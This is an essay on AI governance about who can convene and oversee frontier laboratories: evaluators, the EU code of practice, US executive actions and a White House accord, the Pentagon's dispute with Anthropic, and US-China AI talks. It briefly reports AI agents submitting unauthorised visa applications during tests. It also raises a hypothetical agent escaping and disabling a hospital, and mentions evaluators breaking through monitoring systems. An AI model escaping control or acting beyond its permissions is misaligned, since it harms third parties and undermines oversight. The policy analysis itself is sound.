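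Suppose five laboratories each release six models a year, and one CAISI team needs four weeks to evaluate each model. The team can finish 13 evaluations a year, so 17 of the 30 models would be released without one. Three teams could just about keep up if the laboratories spread out their releases, but laboratories tend to release models close together. Even a fully staffed CAISI would lack agreed ways to measure some of the dangers the blueprint covers, including loss of control. OpenAI would have CAISI develop these methods with the companies it would test.

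Khan suggests that government could do the assessments itself. She thinks this might be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories.

### Do bank supervisors need penalties?

Amodei defends embedded evaluators by pointing to banking, where some supervisors work inside the banks. Karpf objects that those supervisors are there only because government requires them, and that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines. Clubic reports that Anthropic acknowledges the comparison is imperfect.

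The history of banking partly supports Amodei's view. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision began by agreement among the banks and became binding only later. In nineteenth-century New York, for example, a private clearing house examined its member banks. The Bank of England supervised London's banks largely by custom until Parliament passed a law in 1979.

But these informal systems had penalties too. A bank that the New York clearing house expelled could no longer easily settle payments with the others. The systems also had trouble with outsiders. The panic of 1907 spread through New York trust companies that had mostly stayed outside the clearing house, and the British law followed a crisis among smaller lenders on the edge of the Bank of England's informal system. Karpf is therefore right that supervision needs a penalty, but the state doesn't have to impose it. AI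 laboratories have no equivalent of the clearing house, so a laboratory that dismissed METR could go on training and selling models much as before.

Penalties don't help if supervisors hesitate to use them. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at the bank and had the legal power to insist on changes. The Fed later concluded in its own review that they had not acted forcefully enough.

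Karpf also worries about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them do, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, he expects the money to come from people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from consulting for the company. That comparison fits Accenture better than METR, which Anthropic doesn't pay, but evaluators from either could leave to work for Anthropic. To limit the same risk in banking, American law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before they can join a bank they examined.

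Staffing is also a problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. METR can still pick the areas that worry it most, but a clean report from six people is weaker evidence than one from a much larger team.

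### What the law would have to add

Private evaluators can already do most of the skilled work of verification. METR and similar organizations have broken through monitoring systems, reconstructed a complicated attack and reviewed confidential risk reports. Where a laboratory has given them good access, a statute would have added little to their findings.

A statute requiring access would matter most at a laboratory that refused to admit private evaluators. Under a pacing agreement, that might be the laboratory its rivals most wanted to check. The terms of voluntary access also vary. If Anthropic lets METR look anywhere while OpenAI restricts assessors to agreed questions, OpenAI can be more confident about Anthropic's compliance than Anthropic can be about OpenAI's. Anthropic may then refuse to slow down.

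Reporting incidents and preserving the records also have to be compulsory, because outsiders can't ask to investigate an incident they have never heard of. A private evaluator can't punish a laboratory for deleting logs or an executive for lying, but a public investigator backed by a court can. Most importantly, an evaluator that finds a dangerous model needs to be able to call somebody with the power to stop it. A laboratory could give its evaluators that power by contract, but it could also end the contract, or break it and pay damages.

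Government does not have to do the testing itself. A law could require every laboratory above a certain size to admit an independent evaluator on terms at least as good as METR's at Anthropic, and forbid the laboratory to dismiss that evaluator without a public agency's consent. The agency would also need the evaluator's unredacted reports and the power to suspend a model. Illinois's annual audits fall short because the state won't require anyone to work inside the laboratory between audits.

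## How reliable have governments been as convenors?

A power to suspend models is of little use if the agency holding it won't act, or acts only against companies it dislikes. Governments can fail as convenors in the same ways. They have been bringing frontier laboratories together since 2023, and some of those efforts have failed while others have survived. The European Union has run the most orderly process so far, while the United States has changed course several times.

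### The EU's code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must document them and respect copyright. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Legislators left the details to a code of practice and told the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to get one written.

The Office invited anyone with a stake to apply, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September 2024, including AI developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment and held separate workshops with the developers.

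The final version came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the companies' duties took effect. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

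More than two dozen companies had signed the code by early August, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer signed.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they can't opt out of the Act's duties. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while Meta, which didn't sign, has to show this some other way. From August 2026 the Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $6 billion for a company with $200 billion in revenue. If the drafters had not finished the code by August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself. The companies were therefore acting in the shadow of hierarchy, and they knew what the Commission could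 do without an agreement, and when.

That probably explains much of why most leading Western laboratories signed a text more demanding than the 2023 White House commitments. Their signatures don't show that the code has made any model safer. Drafting also took more than nine months, which would be too long if a laboratory had just found that its agents were attacking other companies.

### Washington's changes of direction

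On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. The White House did not invite Meta. An official said the meeting was for companies leading the field, especially in consumer products. But Meta had released its LLaMA model to researchers in February, and the weights had leaked within days. The meeting therefore lacked the company with the most recent experience of such a leak. The omission was easy to correct, and Meta joined the White House's voluntary commitments in July.

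In October 2023, President Biden went beyond voluntary promises. He used the Defense Production Act to issue an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting requirement had lasted less than 15 months, and neither creating nor ending it took a vote in Congress.

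The government's AI institute lasted better. Biden's Commerce Department founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to be industry's main contact in government and focus its tests on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome regulation abroad. Its staff still tested American models, and found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that year.

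On 4 August 2026 the White House tried again to bring the laboratories together, meeting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss how government would review frontier models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that there was no plan yet to publish the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

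Then Amodei called for the industry to slow down together. Axios reported that within two days Trump had dismissed the idea of guardrails, writing that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. He still convened the laboratories' leaders on 29 September, and promised the same day not to "stifle" AI. He was willing to convene the laboratories but not to discuss the slowdown that several of them wanted. A government that opposes a slowdown can use its own meeting to prevent discussion of one.

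### The White House Accord

The document that came out of that meeting, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is one page long. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI.) The companies that signed agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring their models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and making sure that models do not break into other systems
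- an internal team to check that this monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it again
- an independent committee of the board to receive both sets of findings and make sure somebody fixes the problems

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Microsoft and Amazon both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the government got fewer of the Forum's members to agree than the Forum had with its information-sharing agreement. But it did get xAI to sign, which had never joined the Forum.

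Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by government or a single method of testing, so each company can choose its own. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and said it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

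None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up Trump's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start". David Sacks seemed more satisfied, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

### What followed

Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of his AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to make recommendations. They should therefore be due in mid-February 2027.

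The task force decided to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, is designing an incident-reporting system for laboratories. The charter proposes examining whether to make reporting compulsory, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

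The task force had already dealt with its first case. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent further submissions, MeriTalk reported. The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but didn't say how they would respond to it.

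At the December meeting, officials and the six signatories set other deadlines besides the one for auditors. Each company is to have an internal team by 31 December, the same day as the auditor deadline, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA reports that the companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

This is more follow-up than many voluntary promises get, and the government organised it. But officials haven't said what will happen to a company that misses a date. The companies also decide what their minimum standards contain, so they could meet every deadline with weak ones.

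### Capture by the largest companies

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of people who each have little at stake. If a rule let five laboratories charge each of 100 million subscribers an extra $5 a year, each laboratory would gain $100 million a year on average, but no subscriber would find $5 worth a day's lobbying.

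Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep newcomers out. He tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to road transport. The limits seemed to favour whichever side was stronger locally. They tended to be higher where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

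The same thing could happen in AI. A small laboratory can't prepare for a government review whose rules it hasn't seen, while the large companies at the August meeting had a chance to influence those rules. The Accord could also become a barrier to small companies if Congress turned it into law. If the auditor, internal team and board committee cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $70 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting smaller companies, as Illinois did with its audit requirement.

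Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more general remedy in 1991, which they called tripartism. A public interest group gets the same information as the regulator and a seat at the negotiating table, so a company that wins over the officials still has to deal with the group. The group can also sue or prosecute if the regulator won't. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that a company might capture the group too, so they wanted rival groups to compete for the seat.

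The EU's process partly did this by publishing drafts and admitting campaigners. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, still complained that separate workshops gave developers better access. They have a point, since 1,000 people commenting on a draft may have less influence than ten companies meeting its drafters. But the developers had to explain how the rules would work in practice, and even if the large companies did capture the code, they didn't all get what they wanted, since Meta disliked the result enough to refuse it.

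Trump's task force is further from tripartism. It will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But people who are only consulted can't sue and may not see what the companies have told officials. The two outside participants named in reports of the charter are Sacks, a technology investor, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

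Industry capture of a government-led process is a stronger reason to open up that process than to prefer a private convenor such as the Frontier Model Forum, which companies already run.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments also use AI themselves, and those uses can conflict with the safeguards they are supposed to encourage. The clearest example is the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

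Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Its terms prohibited using the models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept this wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

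Hegseth went further than a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms and buys elsewhere. On 3 March he formally declared that using Anthropic's model Claude in his department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". The department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside the designation under the law that covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She held that a company openly enforcing its contract did not fit that description. She also concluded that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation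 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. They had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but thought intentions irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly.

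The Pentagon had a reasonable concern, since an army can't rely on software that might refuse an order its supplier disapproves of. But the ruling puts laboratories in an awkward position, because one part of government wants them to control what their models do, while another may treat a control built into the model as a security risk, whatever the reason for it.

The dispute also affects the convening. Hegseth sits on Clayton's task force, and Michael, who is designing the incident reporting system, works for Hegseth, so Anthropic will report its failures through a system designed by the department that blacklisted it. Amodei did go to the White House four days after losing in the appeals court, but a government's invitation is hard to refuse, so his attendance is weak evidence that he trusted the government.

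A convenor need not be neutral about everything, and no available convenor is. Nvidia sells chips to the companies it brings together, and members pay for the Forum. Whether the host has an interest in the particular question under discussion matters more. The Pentagon is a poor host for talks about the military use of AI, but its interest is much closer to everyone else's on preventing the theft of model weights. Courts also help, but they are slow. Lin's decision came almost six months after the blacklisting.

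### Convenor and investigator

The day after the Accord, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, then became a vice chair of Clayton's task force.

An investigation can help a convenor by uncovering what a laboratory wouldn't volunteer, and it gives the laboratory a reason to take meetings seriously. But lawyers advise companies under investigation to say as little as possible.

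American aviation dealt with a similar conflict by separating the collection of reports from punishment. In 1975 the aviation regulator set up a scheme for pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which does not regulate pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days, but this policy does not cover crimes or accidents.

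CAISI could play the role for AI that NASA plays in aviation safety reporting, since it tests models but can't punish anyone. Removing names would help much less than it does in aviation, because an expert could often guess which of five laboratories had produced a given incident. Laboratories would therefore depend mainly on a legal promise that the FTC wouldn't use their reports against them. That promise would need exceptions, because a laboratory shouldn't escape responsibility for breaking into a hospital's computer systems by reporting it promptly.

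### What elections change

The revoked executive order shows that a new president can undo a predecessor's work in a day. Congress can make this harder by writing an institution and its duties into law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised Clayton's task force for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress, and OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent.

But a statute does not guarantee that an institution will survive. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law to give its members expert advice. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and stopped funding the Office the next year. It closed, although Congress never repealed the law that created it. A statutory AI institute would therefore need secure funding, for example from fees paid directly by laboratories. Fees would again raise the concern that laboratories could capture the institute,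 unless every laboratory had to pay and none could set the amount.

An institution can also survive without a statute. A Conservative government created Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Parliament had passed no law to protect it when Labour won the July 2024 election. Labour kept it and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The British and American institutes both had staff with skills that laboratories and security officials found useful, which may have protected the institutes better than their legal status did.

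Arm's-length bodies offer some protection from politicians, but less than they used to in the United States. The FTC is meant to be independent, and its commissioners serve fixed terms, but Trump dismissed both of its Democratic commissioners in March 2025. A private body with a public charter, like the National Academy of Sciences, is harder for a president to take over. But it cannot make a laboratory attend, and it depends on public money for much of its work.

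California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws when the federal government would not. A laboratory doing business in all three states must meet the strictest rule on each point. Trump's *2025 AI Action Plan* proposed steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois still passed its audit law the following year.

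The states have replaced some federal regulation but have done little to replace the federal government as a convenor. When the five state lawmakers wanted an agreement on pacing in September, they asked the laboratories to negotiate it themselves.

### Why some efforts lasted

| Effort | What supported it | What had become of it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Duties and fines in the AI Act | In use, without Meta |
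| Biden's executive order | The president's authority | Revoked after less than 15 months |
| US AI institute | Voluntary agreements and useful staff | Renamed, with a different mandate, and still testing models |
| UK AI institute | Ministers' support, a large budget and useful staff | Renamed, and still testing models |
| White House Accord | The companies' word and the president's attention | First deadlines still to come |

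The efforts that lasted had support that didn't depend on one politician. In Europe, companies had little to gain by walking out of the talks, because their legal duties would have applied even if the talks had failed. No law required laboratories to work with the two institutes, but the laboratories had their own reasons to want the tests. Biden's order imposed a legal duty but didn't last, because one person could cancel it.

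Inviting everyone seems to matter more for an agreement's fairness than for its survival. Meta signed the White House commitments in July 2023 despite being left out of the May meeting, and it refused to sign the EU code although the EU had admitted almost everyone to the drafting. These are only a few cases, and the code is less than two years old, so a future Commission might enforce it weakly or legislators might change the AI Act.

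The Accord has neither kind of support so far. No law obliges the companies to keep their promises, and they could do most of what they promised without the White House. The Accord could still gain legal backing if Clayton recommends compulsory incident reports in February and Congress agrees. Before then, officials will have to decide how to respond if a signatory has no auditor on 31 December. If they do nothing, the other five will have less reason to meet the January deadlines.

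## Who can bring in other countries and the wider public?

All six companies that signed the White House Accord are American. A worldwide slowdown would also need Chinese developers to take part, and most of the people a serious failure could harm live in countries with no frontier laboratory. Governments have tried to bring these groups in through summits, the United Nations and direct talks. Scientists and companies have also tried, but they have fewer powers than governments.

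### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and the agenda has changed with the host. At Bletchley, the British government concentrated on frontier risks. The countries that attended agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead a scientific report on the subject. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained in an open letter that the summit had shut out the communities and workers AI would affect most.

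The South Korean and British governments kept safety on the agenda at the Seoul summit, where companies made frontier safety commitments that several of them have since weakened. France then renamed the event the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment, jobs and the environment. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, which Britain found vague about global governance and weak on national security.

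India wanted its summit to be about development and access to AI. The United States endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration, but its chief delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected any global governance of AI. Laboratories promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These promises were much less demanding than the ones they had made at Seoul.

| Summit | Hosts | Who signed | Who held back |
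|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU | China, from a separate agreement on testing models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | About 60 countries | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations | Neither the United States nor China |

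The summits attracted more signatories as their safety commitments became less demanding. A country with no frontier laboratory and too few doctors may reasonably care more about getting access to AI than about controlling the pace of its development. But the US government also changed its position on safety between the Seoul and Paris summits, so four summits can't show how much of the shift came from inviting more countries.

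### Institutes and the United Nations

Government AI institutes have a smaller forum, an international network launched in November 2024 by ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The members run joint tests, partly to learn how much the results depend on the language of the questions or the way testers set up the model. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it. China was not a founding member and has set up its own association of research bodies as a counterpart to the foreign institutes.

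In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed building on the network to create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would monitor how countries regulate frontier training. So far the network's members have agreed on ways to measure models, which is useful preparation, but they cannot inspect one another's data centres.

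The UN includes nearly every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and publish yearly assessments. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel has already shown its value with its findings on the Hugging Face attack. But its mandate excludes military AI and bars it from telling governments what to do.

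The UN dialogue is open to all member states, and to companies and campaigners. The General Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks that such bodies can signal willingness to talk, but that the UN's habit of seeking consensus tends to weaken whatever it agrees. The UN can't overrule a country that doesn't want to regulate its own companies.

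### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have talked about AI on and off since 2023. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that year to start discussions, and their officials met in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said China sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two presidents still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

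The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing AI talks with China until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not up for negotiation. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with another exchange due by November.

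The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two sides' accounts, which were similar in substance but used different names. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term, while the Chinese foreign ministry went on calling them the "AI Dialogue". The omissions in the White House account are a bigger problem. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the communication channel on AI incidents, and did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what the two sides would tell each other.

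If an American laboratory's AI agent escaped and shut down a hospital in Shanghai, the planned hotline between the United States and China would help only if the laboratory noticed and told its government, the government judged the incident serious enough to report, and Beijing believed it was an accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to require major companies at home to report serious incidents. The United States has not done this, so the hotline could go unused during the kind of accident it is meant for.

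Chinese negotiators apparently left the details for November because they ran out of time in September. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which reprints a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, lists what China and the United States might discuss next. They could agree on what counts as a severe risk, set deadlines for reporting incidents and decide what happens if somebody fails to report. The commentary also calls for more countries to have a voice.

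Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. The Chinese foreign ministry more cautiously wrote that AI should stay under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

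It is less clear whether the promised dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date as 27 November, but no public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December, though it may have happened quietly. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Nobody has reported that this delayed the dialogue, but running AI talks through a trade mechanism exposes them to trade disputes. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

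### Scientists without a mandate

Scientists have sometimes kept talking when governments could not. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. They came as individuals, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The Pugwash conferences became a regular back channel between American and Soviet scientists, some of whom advised their governments.

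The conferences' part in the nuclear test ban shows how much such a channel can achieve. The main obstacle to a complete ban was that seismographs couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviets suspected them of wanting to spy. In 1962, scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed putting sealed automatic seismic stations on each country's territory, which would reduce the need for visits. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the idea of a few stations and offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans lowered their demand to seven, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

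Scientists could work out what a seismograph would detect, but the decision on how many foreigners to admit into the Soviet Union was Khrushchev's alone. The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, concludes that it banned only what the parties could see from a distance. He adds that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

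The closest equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. They bring together Western scientists such as Bengio and Chinese scientists such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" for AI. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and none should help people build weapons of mass destruction. The participants could agree on this in days because they had no mandate from any government, but their agreement did not bind any government or company.

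The AI scientists also know less about their subject than the early Pugwash scientists did about theirs. Some of those physicists had built the bomb. Many leading academics in AI have never seen the details of a current frontier training run, because the laboratories keep them secret. However, some of the Chinese participants advise their government, so their conclusions can reach the people in charge.

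Chinese institutions host similar work. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, a government-backed organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led jointly from Beijing and Cambridge. Its contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, none of which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and from African, Arab and Sri Lankan bodies. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The report leaves out military uses. It finds that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which suggests that Triolo's condition for a working hotline would be hard to meet in most places.

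Unofficial talks can also change what countries want. Sinha describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a two-country race. In one scenario, the leader would pause, but the country behind would use the pause to catch up. This scenario ends if the country behind comes to see catastrophe as worse, but not if its chip supply is cut.

For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that the country that is behind values overtaking its rival at 100 and a joint pause at 40, and would lose 500 in a catastrophe. If it thinks racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 100 − 25, or 75, so it races. At 15%, racing is worth only 25, so it prefers the pause. The break-even point is 12%. Evidence that raised a government's estimate from 5% to 15% would therefore make it prefer the pause, which no threat in this example could do. A government might believe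 such evidence more readily from its own scientists than from a foreign rival.

### Inspectors and chips

Scientists could also make inspection easier to accept. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept a treaty that gives outsiders access to secret model weights and training processes. Belfield describes a method that might avoid this, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly selected chips in a data centre. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing. American and Chinese researchers could test this on a small cluster and publish how often it fails, but auditors would still need access to real data centres, which only governments can promise.

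The incentive Belfield proposes for joining also depends on governments. Countries that failed to regulate frontier training properly would be barred from importing advanced chips. This could work because a handful of companies control many steps in making those chips. But the United States kept chips out of the September talks, although China had wanted to discuss little else in 2024. Access to chips may also be losing its value as an incentive. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can legally buy, while they try to build their own. He thinks they are many years behind. If he is right, there is still time to bargain over chips, though it is limited.

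### A crisis or a coalition

In its assessment of global AI governance, Chatham House argues that binding, enforceable coordination is currently "close to impossible" on many questions. The United States sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, the United States and China don't trust each other on military AI, and smaller countries want growth and access. Chatham House expects that a serious crisis may be needed to change this, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety and the 2008 crash did for banking.

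Recent events mostly fit this view. Mythos revived the talks between Washington and Beijing, and the channel they agreed on is the kind of narrow cooperation that Chatham House thinks is still possible. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. But "close to impossible" describes present politics, which can change. American and Soviet leaders signed the test ban ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, drawing on technical work scientists had already done. Chatham House warns that a crisis tends to produce badly designed rules if nobody has prepared.

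In June, Amodei responded to the deadlock by proposing a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their regulation, share chips among themselves and restrict their adversaries' access. Jordan Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a closed group couldn't verify what the countries it distrusted most were doing, and that its rules would lack legitimacy because those countries would have had no part in writing them. Ryan also points out that poor countries with weak hospitals and cyber defences are among the most exposed to AI's dangers, yet they appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits. By September, Amodei had added an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, which answers part of the criticism.

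Ryan prefers the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which admitted rivals as well as friends. Its history gives some support to both of them. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and other countries then won changes, including a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. So a small group can evidently start the process. But India thought the treaty unequal, refused to join and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Sinha has a similar complaint about AI today, writing that for a country in third place, every measure that slows China slows everyone else too.

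### Consultation and a say

Legitimacy means that people accept somebody's right to make a decision, even if they dislike the result. Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of legitimacy, one that comes from people taking part in decisions and one that comes from good results. A laboratory that prevented every disaster might earn the second kind without consulting the public.

People can take part in a decision and still have little influence over it. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, ranked forms of participation on a ladder with eight rungs. She put consultation on the fourth rung and called it tokenism, because officials can consult people and then ignore them. People have a say only from the sixth rung up, where they can negotiate with the decision-makers or make the decisions themselves.

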